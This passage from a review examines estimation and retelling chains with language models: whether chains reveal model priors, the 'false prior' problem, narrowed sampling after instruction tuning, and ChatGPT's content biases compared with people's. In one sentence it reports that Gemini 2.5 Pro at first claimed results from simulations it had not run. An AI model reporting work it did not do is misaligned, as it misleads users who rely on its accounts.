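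Yan and colleagues then changed the description of player A. GPT-4.1's average prediction of how much player B would return ranged from 30% to 45%, depending on who A was. To explain the differences, they ran chains with four invented characters, one for each combination of high or low warmth and high or low competence. Warmth alone raised the predicted return by 16 percentage points and competence alone by about 2. When a character had both, the prediction rose by another 9 points on top of those two effects.

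They next asked GPT-4.1 to rate real people on both traits. It rated Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90. From these ratings, the fitted formula predicts returns of about 30% to Musk and 43% to Gandhi. The formula explained 81% of the variation in the chains' results across all the public figures and occupations they tried. Because the ratings and the chains both come from GPT-4.1, this fit shows that the model is consistent across two quite different tasks. The experiment did not test whether people would treat Musk and Gandhi this way.

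### Estimating a prior without a chain

Griffiths has since worked on a method that needs no chain. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) use prompts that give no reason to prefer any answer and measure the probability the model assigns to each one. In one task, they showed three small models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted each letter along the alphabet. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but every model favoured some of them. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one particular shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

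With uninformative prompts, the estimated prior is essentially an average of the model's log odds across prompts. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the model gives the first a probability of 90% in one prompt and 50% in another, its estimated prior is 75%. Cheng and colleagues say they don't assume the model performs Bayesian inference.

The method was also applied to questions about social groups where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B looked about equally biased on disability and religion on a standard bias score, but its estimated priors were quite different. It rarely chose "unknown" on disability, while on religion it mostly did, and its few remaining answers leaned toward the stereotype.

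This approach doesn't require deciding when a chain has settled, but it does require access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of possible answers. Cheng and colleagues have so far tried it only on prompts that contain no evidence. Chains can work with any model that returns a number, even if its developer doesn't reveal its probabilities.

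## Do the models sample from a posterior?

The priors that researchers have drawn from estimation chains all depend on the assumption that the model samples its answers from a posterior. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu show that a model's chains can end in a distribution that looks like a prior even when the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same data. They call this a "false prior", and their main example is the coin task.

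### A model that repeats the proportion it sees

Suppose a model sees x heads in n flips and always predicts the same proportion, x/n, for future flips. The program then flips a simulated coin n times with that chance of heads. On average the new proportion equals the old one, so the model has no preference for heads or tails. Individual chains still wander, because ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads may well give six heads or eight. A chain that reaches ten heads in ten can never leave, because the model then predicts 100 heads in 100 and the program flips a coin that always lands heads. A chain that reaches zero heads also stays there.

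Every chain therefore ends at all heads or all tails. Since the average proportion of heads across chains never changes, the share of chains that end at all heads must equal the starting proportion. Of the chains that begin with three heads in ten, 30% end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

The speed of this drift also has a simple formula. Let θ be the coin's current chance of heads. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is 0.25 for an even coin and zero at either extreme, so it measures how much variation a chain has left. If X is the number of heads in the next n flips, then

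expected value of (X/n)(1 − X/n) = (1 − 1/n) × θ(1 − θ).

With ten flips, the expected remaining variation falls by a tenth at each step, so about 28% (0.9¹²) is left after twelve steps. If the chains started, as GPT-4's did, from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, about two-thirds of them would by then be at exactly 0 or 100 heads. Most of GPT-4's coin chains ended near 0 or 100, as one would expect from a model that copies the proportion in its prompt.

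A learner with a flat prior also repeats the observed proportion if it picks the most probable value from its posterior instead of sampling, because x/n is the chance of heads that makes the observed flips most likely. Its chains suggest that it expects only two-headed and two-tailed coins, even though it considers every degree of bias equally plausible.

### Changing the starting value

The starting value eventually stops affecting a chain of posterior samplers, but it keeps affecting a chain that repeats proportions. Cui and Yu test for this difference by running chains from several starting values and comparing the final distributions. If the distributions agree, they take the model to be sampling, and if not, they conclude that it is probably answering deterministically. They applied the test to six models at a temperature of 1.

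| Model | Where its coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |
| GPT-4o | Nearly all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Nearly all tails | No |

For GPT-4o mini, the share of chains ending at all heads rose in step with the starting proportion of heads, as the formula for a repeating model predicts. This is good evidence that its chains did not reveal a prior.

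GPT-4o passed the test, but Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave the all-tails end but not the all-heads end. For example, a model could repeat the observed proportion except after ten tails in a row, when it predicts 5 heads in 100 instead of none. The next ten flips would then include at least one head 40% of the time, which would move the chain away from all tails. It could never leave all heads, so every chain would eventually end there, wherever it started. Cui and Yu therefore attribute GPT-4o's result to the repeated prompting and not to a belief that coins always land heads. But this means that GPT-4o passed the test with an endpoint that they don't accept as its prior.

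Failing the test does not rule out sampling either. If a sampler has a strongly U-shaped prior, its chains also depend on their starting values for a very long time, as the convergence formula for proportions shows. Over a dozen steps, they would look much like GPT-4o mini's. A more direct check is to send the model one prompt many times, because a sampler's answers would vary much more widely than a repeater's.

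All six models passed the lifespan test. The maximum-likelihood estimate of a man's lifespan is his current age, because if his age is drawn uniformly from his lifespan, any particular age is more probable the shorter the life. A model that gave this estimate would predict that every man is about to die, and none of the six did. This rules out maximum likelihood, but the models could still be following a different deterministic rule.

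### Passing the test without sampling

Suppose that men live to 60, 80 or 100, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and that a model always answers with the median of its posterior. For a man of 60 or younger, the posterior probabilities are 32%, 48% and 19%, so the median is 80. For a man between 61 and 80, a lifespan of 60 is impossible, and the median is still 80. The model answers 100 only for a man over 80.

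Once a chain reaches 80, the program draws only ages up to 80, so the model answers 80 from then on. If the model answers 100, the next age is 80 or less four times in five, and the chain then moves to 80. Every chain therefore settles at 80 within a few steps, wherever it starts. The model passes Cui and Yu's test, although half of its prior probability is on 60 and 100.

Real chains of lifespans do not end on a single number, but a milder version of the same problem is compatible with varied answers. Suppose that the model samples, but squares its posterior probabilities first and rescales them to add up to one. (Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would do this to a model whose probabilities matched the posterior.)

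| How the model answers | Chains at 60 | Chains at 80 | Chains at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Squares the posterior, then samples | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| Gives the posterior median | 0% | 100% | 0% |

No choice of starting value would reveal that the second row is wrong. In fact, no experiment with uniformly drawn ages would. For a man of age *a*, the posterior probability of each lifespan h ≥ *a* is proportional to p(h)/h. Its square is

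[p(h)/h]² = [p(h)²/h] × (1/h),

which is exactly the posterior of an ordinary sampler whose prior is proportional to p(h)²/h. That prior is the 22%, 65% and 13% in the table. A model with broad expectations and a habit of favouring the likeliest answer thus behaves, for every age in the prompt, like a model with narrower expectations.

In the coin task, how a model answers can completely change the shape of the result. The chains below all have a flat prior and pass on ten flips.

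| How the model answers | Prediction after 7 heads in 10 | Where its chains settle |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | Varies around 67 | Evenly from 0 to 100 |
| Gives the posterior mean | 67 | In a hump around 50, with a standard deviation of 22 |
| Gives the most probable value | 70 | At 0 or 100, depending on the start |

The two Claude models produced a hump around one half. It could reflect a sensible expectation that most coins are fair, or a flat prior combined with a tendency to report the mean. A much narrower hump than the one in the table would require some expectation of fair coins.

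### What the experimenter assumes

Zhu and Griffiths counted a chain as settled once their Mann–Whitney test no longer found a significant difference between steps at the 5% level. But the test can miss a real difference. With 100 chains, it misses a shift of 0.4 standard deviations about one time in five, and smaller shifts more often.

The Mann–Whitney test misses some changes no matter how many chains there are. Suppose that at one step every chain predicts 50 heads, and at a later step half of them predict 0 and half predict 100. The later predictions are above 50 as often as they are below it, so the test detects no difference. This explains how GPT-4's coin chains could count as settled after one step while they were still spreading toward the extremes. A test that compares whole distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, would have detected the spread.

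Zhu and Griffiths also chose generic likelihoods, which may not match GPT-4's. In the example with three lifespans, suppose that under the model's likelihood, the chance of a question about a man rises in proportion to his age, so that a question about a man of 60 is twice as likely as one about a man of 30. The likelihood of age *a* is then about 2*a*/h² instead of 1/h. If the model samples perfectly from the resulting posterior while the program keeps drawing ages uniformly, the chain settles at p(h)/h, rescaled to add up to one. That gives 32% for 60, 48% for 80 and 19% for 100. The chain therefore overstates the model's prior probability of death at 60, even with perfect sampling.

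Researchers could check for this by stating the rule in the prompt, for example by saying that a computer picked the age at random from all the years of the man's life. If the endpoint moved, the model had been assuming a different rule.

### Training that narrows the answers

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that training a base model to follow instructions concentrates its probability on fewer answers. When told to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. The temperature was 1 throughout. On some tasks the model favored its top answer by more than a million to one, which no permitted temperature could undo.

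The effect grew with each stage of training in OLMo-2, whose developers released a version of the model from every stage. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between its answers and the requested distribution, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more words of ordinary text and code did slightly better than its base model (0.17 against 0.20). The instruction-trained version did far worse (0.54).

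*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for random digits. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base model put no more than 14% on any digit. Newer and larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro, also failed to sample from simple distributions across separate calls.

Estimation chains don't involve picking random numbers, so these failures aren't direct evidence that the chains fail. A model may answer "42" because people often do when they need a random number, and still vary its estimates of lifespans. GPT-4's lifespan estimates did vary. But if instruction training makes answers less varied in general, chains with chat models will tend to end in distributions that are too narrow, as in the squaring example. Running the same chain on a base model and its chat version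 would show how much narrower the chat version's distribution is.

Sampled answers may also be systematically biased. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that they shift away from what is statistically likely and toward an ideal value. A chain about weekly hours of exercise, for example, could then end somewhere between the model's estimate of what people do and its ideal amount, whatever the starting value.

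One way around the sampling problem is to have a program do the sampling. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution well even when it couldn't draw from it. This is unsurprising on the artificial tasks, where the prompt contained the right percentages. The result is more impressive for 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where simulating 100 respondents one at a time gave an average distance of 0.46 from the real answers, and asking once for the whole distribution gave 0.22. In a chain, the model could state its probabilities for the man's age at death, and a program could draw one age from them at random. But the chain would then depend on the model's stated expectations, which researchers had hoped to avoid relying on.

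### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

*AutoElicit* directly compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated prior with the prior it uses to make predictions. The tasks were medical predictions, such as how far a patient's diabetes will progress, based on a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. To get the stated prior, the researchers asked the model for its best guess of each weight and its uncertainty, using 100 wordings of the task. To get the prior it used, they told it to act as a weighted-sum formula and predict outcomes for made-up patients, without showing it any real cases. They then worked out which weights would have given those predictions.

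The two priors differed on all five tasks, from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. The weights the model used often centred near zero, which would suggest little knowledge of which measurements mattered. The researchers suspect that the model had relevant knowledge but did not use it when making predictions. Some of the gap may come from the measurement. The stated prior includes the uncertainty that the model reported, while the prior inferred from its predictions includes only their variation, which would be too small if the model tended to repeat its best guess.

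The researchers then showed the model 25 real cases and checked whether its predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires, given the prior it had been using. They roughly did for diabetes but not for heart disease. The researchers left out two other tasks because the model's predictions no longer fit the required kind of formula once it had seen the cases, and they did not send it the private patient data on urinary infections. One of the two usable tests succeeded, and the model is now old, so the results are little evidence either way.

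### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Other researchers have tested the same question with simpler data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Imagining further data should not change its prediction on average. For example, a learner with a flat prior who has seen seven heads in ten flips gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If it imagines that flip, its prediction rises to 9/13 after heads and falls to 8/13 after tails. The average is

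2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

the same as before. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues showed models 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but violations were more common over 100. Most models also failed with normally distributed numbers. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that small chances of error at each step add up over a long sequence, so they concentrated on fairly short ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on their test and reports a way to make a model's predictions coherent by stabilizing them.

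Estimation chains are a much less demanding test of this property, because every prompt is new and contains at most a few numbers. The better results on short sequences also suggest a coin chain that doesn't ask for estimates. The experimenter could have the model continue ten flips with ten more, then pass only the new flips to the next step. Griffiths and Kalish's result for learners that average over hypotheses implies that the flips' distribution would converge to the model's prior predictive distribution, and the model would only need to predict well one flip at a time.

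Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion. All of their models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Base models largely ignored a statement of how often the coin landed heads, but adjusted when shown examples. The researchers also showed the models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips at 25%. A Bayesian model that gave slightly less weight to older flips matched the models' predictions well, and in some cases almost perfectly. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change would also give older flips less weight, so doing this isn't necessarily an error.

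Their results also suggest that a "prior for coins" depends on the question. Llama 3.1 8B favoured heads when Gupta and colleagues asked about a single flip, while the coin chains of the larger Llama 3.1 70B ended at few heads. The difference in model size or in prompts could account for the reversal.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found larger errors in how models update. They showed seven open models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared the probability each gave to heads with that of a Bayesian with a flat prior. Smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to one half, and larger models' estimates often moved too far toward 0 or 1. The second error would be serious in a chain, because a model that sees seven heads in ten and predicts 80 in 100 exaggerates a little at every step. Its chains move toward the extremes even faster than those of a model that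 repeats proportions.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) focus on how much accuracy a model loses by departing from Bayes' rule. They confirm that changing the order of the examples can change a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian inference. But after 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.02 bits per flip worse than an ideal Bayesian's. We can learn little about the model's prior from this, because after 256 flips almost any prior gives the same prediction. Their results for short prompts are more relevant. The model's probabilities were closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed proportions, and after a single example it could still give as much as 68% to symbols it hadn't yet seen, whereas a model that simply repeated the observed proportions would give them 0%.

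This is compatible with the result for GPT-4o mini, because Chlon and colleagues measured the probability of the next symbol, whereas Cui and Yu asked for a number of heads in 100 flips. A model could predict the next flip as a Bayesian would and still write the same round number whenever someone asks for an estimate. Chlon and colleagues also say that their experiments are not evidence of literal posterior sampling.

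Newer models can calculate a posterior very well when they have room to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the rules linking the classes to experimental results, and the results so far. Without reasoning, none of the five models they tested computed the posterior accurately. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified the right protein as well as an ideal Bayesian did. When the rules were too complicated for a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first reported the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it solved those cases too.

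Models do worst on quick answers like the single-number replies in GPT-4's chains. But letting a model reason might not help. If asked about seven heads in ten flips, a reasoning model might well calculate the posterior mean and answer 67 every time. Although that would be better Bayesian reasoning, it would be worse as sampling from the posterior, so the model's chains would end in a distribution narrower than its prior.

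Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent. A model would be inconsistent if, for example, it gave one outcome a 60% chance and its only alternative 50%. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule they tested in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A chain consists entirely of separate conversations. If the answers are inconsistent, they may not come from a single prior, and the chain will settle on a compromise, as BERT's chains do.

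### Predicting new answers

The best defence of Zhu and Griffiths's results is that a prior from one set of chains is a useful summary of the model's behaviour if it predicts the model's answers to new questions. This holds even if the model does not sample exactly from a posterior. GPT-4's prior for causes, drawn from chains with samples of 16 DNA fragments, also helped to predict its judgments about samples of 8 and 32.

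But Zhu and Griffiths compared those judgments only with the mean of each posterior, and a false prior can pass that check. For example, the chains of the model that repeats proportions suggest an extreme U-shaped prior, under which the posterior mean after seven heads in ten is almost exactly 70. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean would be 67. The model answers 70, so the comparison would favour the U-shaped prior even though the model has no prior about coins.

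Researchers could detect the mistake from the variation in the answers. After seven heads in ten flips, a sampler with the U-shaped prior would give answers with a standard deviation of about 14, while the repeating model would say 70 every time. A hundred calls with the same prompt would be enough to distinguish them, and researchers could easily run the same check on any estimation chain.

For lifespans, even this check cannot distinguish the model that squares its posterior from a sampler with a narrower prior, because the two give exactly the same answers. The narrower prior is safe to use for predicting the model's answers about a man of 45, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how much probability the model would assign to a death at 100 if prompted to describe the whole distribution.

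## Retelling chains compared between people and models

Retelling chains lack the benchmark that estimation chains have, because nobody can calculate how an ideal Bayesian would retell a story. Researchers can instead compare a model's retellings with those of people given the same story. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) did this with ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, using material from five earlier studies of human chains to test whether ChatGPT would keep the same kinds of content that people keep.

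The study used the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was running on 9 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its results may not hold for current models.

### Five experiments with ChatGPT

In four of the experiments, ChatGPT was asked to summarize a story, make it shorter and leave out information if necessary. It then got the same request for its own summary, and again for the summary of that summary. Each story went through five of these three-step chains.

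The first story came from Kashima's study of gender stereotypes. Sarah has promised to cook dinner for her partner James's boss but goes out drinking with friends, and James, who vacuumed the house that morning, ends up whipping the cream. The second follows an 18-year-old on a long journey. Her seatbelt is broken and her neighbour has a nasty cold, but she is moved to business class and finds some money. The third, about a student called Nancy, covers forest fires, directions to a swimming pool, a missed lecture and an affair with a married professor. The fifth experiment used two invented creation myths, with details such as hairs from a man's chin turning into spiders.

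The fourth experiment was about threats. ChatGPT read a report on a product, such as running shoes that can cause sprained ankles, and chose seven of eight statements to tell a friend who wanted to buy it. It then chose six of those seven, and so on down to three. Each of the three products had five chains.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which parts of each story survived retelling by using the original researchers' division of the stories into short statements, each labelled by type. They split the coding between them, and a third person who didn't know the predictions repeated it for every experiment except the one on threats, where ChatGPT's choices needed no interpretation. Agreement between the coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

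The table gives the percentage-point difference in survival between two kinds of content, averaged over the steps of the chains. The original studies used different statistical methods, so the last column gives only the direction of the result with people.

| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | 6 | Same overall, but reversed early in the chains |
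| Negative events | Positive events | 12 | Same |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32 | Same, but with no extra advantage for gossip |
| Threats | Neutral statements | 52 | Same |
| Other drawbacks of a product | Neutral statements | 7 | Same |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive content | All other content in the myths | 8 | Same |

The journey story also had eight ambiguous sentences. In one, a young man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these sentences negatively, as people had.

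Several of the differences are small. The dinner party story has 19 statements that fit gender stereotypes and 16 that go against them, so a 6-point difference is about one statement per summary. The journey story has eight negative and eight positive events, so a 12-point difference is also about one event per summary. The myth result combines three kinds of content, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured biologically counterintuitive details in particular.

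All the differences were statistically significant. However, ChatGPT's summaries of a given story had varied little in pretests, and most of the changes happened in the first step, so the 15 summaries of the dinner party are close to being copies of one summary. The statistical significance therefore shows that ChatGPT treated this story consistently, but it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would treat a different story about a couple.

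The threat result is so large that ChatGPT must have kept both threats at every step of every chain. On average over the five steps, five of the eight statements remain. If both threats always stay, the other six statements (two drawbacks and four neutral ones) share the remaining three places, so they survive half the time on average. Since drawbacks survive 7 percentage points more often than neutral statements, the neutral statements survive 48% of the time, 52 points below the threats.

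### Where the biases might come from

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to ChatGPT's training text, arguing that a language model's biases can only come from its training material. People like to pass on gossip, threats and bad news, so these are common in their writing, and a model trained on that writing picks up the same biases.

However, summaries often leave out what readers could guess, so a detail doesn't survive just because similar details are common in the training text. If ChatGPT assigned a high probability to James choosing the wine, it might have left the wine out for that reason. People may also have left out predictable details early in Kashima's chains, when they kept more of the details that went against the stereotype.

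The ambiguous sentences are better evidence of an expectation because ChatGPT had to add something the text left open. Deciding that the young man is a thief resembles using a prior to make an inference from incomplete data. However, "take an old woman's bag" may simply suggest theft in ordinary English.

A story's structure could also explain part of the result. The first paragraph of the dinner party story contains six statements that fit gender stereotypes, including James's job and his hoped-for promotion, and none that go against them. A summary that keeps the opening will therefore look stereotyped. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that what language models include in a summary depends partly on its position in the text. A preference for plot over background is a less likely explanation, because 10 of the 16 statements that go against stereotypes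 are part of the plot in the original coding, compared with 9 of the 19 that fit them.

Researchers could test this by swapping the names, so that James promises to cook for Sarah's boss and then goes out drinking. Statements that fitted the stereotype would now go against it, but their order and place in the plot would stay the same. If ChatGPT still kept the same events, that would mean its summaries had followed the story's structure.

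In the journey story, the negative events tend to have consequences. The broken seatbelt leads to the seat in business class, and the neighbour's cold leads to a request to move. Several of the positive statements only report that Sarah is excited or comfortable, and a short summary can easily leave them out. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found something similar in summaries of Amazon reviews, where the most common change of tone was from positive to neutral. This may be partly because most Amazon reviews are positive.

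In the threat experiment, the question alone may explain the model's preference for threats. The model was asked which statements were "most important to tell" the friend so that he would make a good decision, and a risk of sprained ankles is a sensible answer whatever the training text contains. The threats also came first in all three lists as Acerbi and Stubbersfield printed them, whereas people in the original study saw the statements in random order.

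Training after the initial learning from text is another possible source. OpenAI had already used human feedback to train the original ChatGPT, although Acerbi and Stubbersfield describe this training as something that sets ChatGPT-4 apart. If the people who rated its answers preferred summaries that mentioned the affair, ChatGPT could have learned from their ratings to retain gossip. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) describes several gender biases and suggests that they came from this later stage, perhaps as a side effect of efforts to make the models sensitive to gender equality. As with estimation chains, comparing a base model with its chat version would help separate the effects of the two stages.

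ChatGPT shared people's biases on this material, but the comparison can't show where ChatGPT's biases came from. People and ChatGPT read the same stories with the same openings, and both answered a question about what a friend most needs to know. We would expect them to agree if ChatGPT learned human preferences from its training text, but also if any competent reader would favour the same content in this material.

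One of the differences between people and ChatGPT probably reflects a change in the material. People kept gossip and other social information about equally well, while ChatGPT clearly favoured gossip. But people received Nancy's four stories in separate chains, whereas ChatGPT received all four as a single text, with the affair at the end. ChatGPT therefore had to divide the space in its summaries between the affair and the directions to the swimming pool, which people never had to do.

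### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the five experiments on current models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of the biases to persist because developers would have little reason to remove, for example, a preference for social information. They thought gender stereotypes were the most likely exception.

The closest recent evidence on stereotypes comes from single stories rather than chains. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using matched prompts for a daughter and a son. The stories for sons put more emphasis on agency (independence and achievement) and less on communion (warmth and connection with others). So at least some stereotypes remain, although a model that writes stereotyped stories won't necessarily favour stereotyped details when it summarizes.

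Newer models may also have biases that their developers introduced by accident. ScienceAlert reports that female animal characters almost disappeared from children's stories in a study of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers had pushed the models toward neutral pronouns to avoid gender bias. If so, a chain with one of these models would partly measure a developer's policy.

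A replication would also need new stories. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) finds that some classic psychological effects appear in language models only when the prompt names the experiment. The story of Sarah and James, its coding and the expected result are now online, so a current model might recognise the story and respond accordingly.

### The same instructions for people and ChatGPT

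*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares how people and ChatGPT retold 116 short stories. Both received the same instructions, to remember a story and retell it to someone else in their own words. Each story had three retellings by people and three by ChatGPT. ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that, while 55–60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new.

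In one of the stories, a lonely old man likes to talk politics with his neighbours while his wife is away looking after their grandchild. All three of ChatGPT's versions are about a lonely man whose neighbours are too busy to talk. By the third human version, the wife is avoiding her husband because they fight over politics, which isn't in the original.

Only the people had to rely on memory, however, because they read the story on one page and wrote their version on the next. They may have invented some details to replace ones they had forgotten.

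When other people rated how happy or sad the stories were, the ratings barely changed over the three retellings, for people or for ChatGPT. This seems to conflict with the bias toward negative events. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the method of measurement, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, while the ratings covered the whole text, including anything new. The bias in the journey story also amounted to only about one event per summary, which readers might not notice.

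ChatGPT's chains changed little after the first step because the summaries were already short, leaving little to cut. The chains had not reached a stationary distribution, because the third version was still plainly about the old man from the original.

### Chains of pictures and words

A comparison with people can also test whether a model has the same expectations about pictures as about words. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) reports chains that used boards of 49 squares, each red or white. In the picture-only chains, a person studied a board for five seconds and then recreated it from memory. In the mixed chains, one person described the board in words and the next made a board from the description. The researchers ran 100 chains of each kind, each with ten boards, first with 348 people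 and then with GPT-4.

In the theory, someone who sees a board infers a pattern μ, such as stripes, using a prior p_S(μ). Someone who reads a description does the same with a prior p_L(μ). If the two priors are equal, adding words does not change where the boards settle, for the same reason as in the original convergence proof. So if chains with and without words settle differently, the priors must differ.

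For example, suppose there are only two patterns, stripes and random scatter, and that people's prior for stripes is 50% when they see a board and 80% when they read a description. If boards and descriptions each match the intended pattern 90% of the time, then 50% of the boards in the picture-only chains will eventually look striped. In the mixed chains, 67% will, which is between that 50% and the 74% that the word prior alone would produce.

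Adding words made people's boards simpler, with more checkerboards, squares and stripes. GPT-4's boards also became simpler, but to a lesser extent. The difference between people and GPT-4 was significant on all three measures of complexity, though only barely on one (p = 0.044). Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's expectations about pictures and words overlap more than people's do, and that it relies on language even when a chain contains only pictures.

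The way GPT-4 responded could explain some of this. In the picture-only chains, it wrote out each board as a grid of ones and zeros instead of drawing it, so those chains already passed through text. GPT-4 also changed more squares per step than people did, even though it had the board in its input and people were working from memory. Some of those changes were presumably mistakes in reading the image. If a newer model copied every board perfectly, the picture-only chain would never move from its starting board and would reveal nothing about the model's expectations.

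### Scoring language models against human chains

Human chains can also provide a standard for judging models that take no part in them. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating models of robust word recognition with serial reproduction*, had 266 people play a spoken game of telephone online. Each person heard a recorded sentence over background noise, repeated it aloud and typed out what they had said. The noise made people use their expectations to guess words they hadn't heard clearly. One chain began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it". About halfway through, the sentence was about a key breaking in a door, and the chain ended with "the key to it is upholding the law".

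The researchers then measured how probable these sentences were under 11 language models, which ranged from simple word counts to neural networks of the 2010s. If people change sentences to be closer to what they expect to hear, a model whose probabilities resemble those expectations should assign higher probability to the later sentences. The researchers measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of a word's probability, so a drop of one bit means the words became twice as probable on average.

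Sentences became more probable under most of the models. With training data taken into account, the increase was greater for models that represent phrase structure or other abstract features of the context than for those that only track the preceding words. People reproduced 82% of the words correctly. Surprisal helped predict which words they would mishear, with improbable words more likely to change.

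The size of the drop is an imperfect score, because it can favour a model that exaggerates people's expectations over one that matches them. If a model squared the probability of every sentence and rescaled the results, its drop in surprisal would roughly double. Scoring the models on the probability they assign to the final sentences would avoid this problem only if those sentences were a fair sample of what people expect. Meylan and colleagues would have preferred that approach, but the sentences were still becoming more probable after 25 steps, so the chains had not converged.

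### Mixing people and models

People and models increasingly work on the same texts, so researchers have also put them in the same chains. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people took part as readers at the end of the chain. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied people as contributors along the chain, with 333 people and GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model by then.

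Each chain had six stages. One contributor planned a short story, another wrote it, and two rounds of reviewing and revising followed. The instruction at each stage was to make the story as creative as possible. Some chains contained only people and some only GPT-4 Turbo. In the others, people did one of the four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest.

Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale. But AI stories written from the same prompt were much more alike, averaging 0.19 on a measure of difference in meaning, against 0.53 for the human stories. Two of the AI chains independently produced stories in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

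People often removed or transformed parts of a story's plot, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated on what was already there. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, an earlier GPT model mainly deleted material. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two models, since the earlier model was asked for a shorter text and GPT-4 Turbo for a more creative one. A tendency seen in one kind of retelling chain may therefore be absent from another.

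In the mixed chains, the final stories were most diverse when people revised (0.40), followed by when they planned (0.36), wrote (0.28) and only reviewed (0.21). The first drafts were about equally diverse whether people had planned or written them. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions then reduced diversity by 0.04 in the chains people had planned and by 0.08 in those they had written. Li and colleagues think GPT-4 Turbo kept most of the ideas in a human plan but changed the wording. Their diversity measure responds to both ideas and wording, so it can't show how much of the loss was in the ideas.

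These chains don't fit the earlier theory of learners with different priors, because each stage had its own task and every contributor also saw the original writing prompt. But as in any chain that alternates between people and a model, the result depends on who acted last. The final text came from a person when people revised, and from GPT-4 Turbo in the other mixed chains. To learn about people or the model from a mixed chain, an experimenter needs to record who produced each version and run all-human and all-model chains for comparison, as Li and colleagues did.

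## Long retelling chains and the states they approach

Acerbi and Stubbersfield's retelling chains with ChatGPT had only three steps, and most of the changes happened in the first. With chains of 50 or 100 steps, researchers can check whether very different starting texts become similar. If they do, the model and its instruction have determined the result, and the chains have reached an attractor. It is less clear whether an attractor reveals anything about the model's priors.

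### Fifty steps with six models

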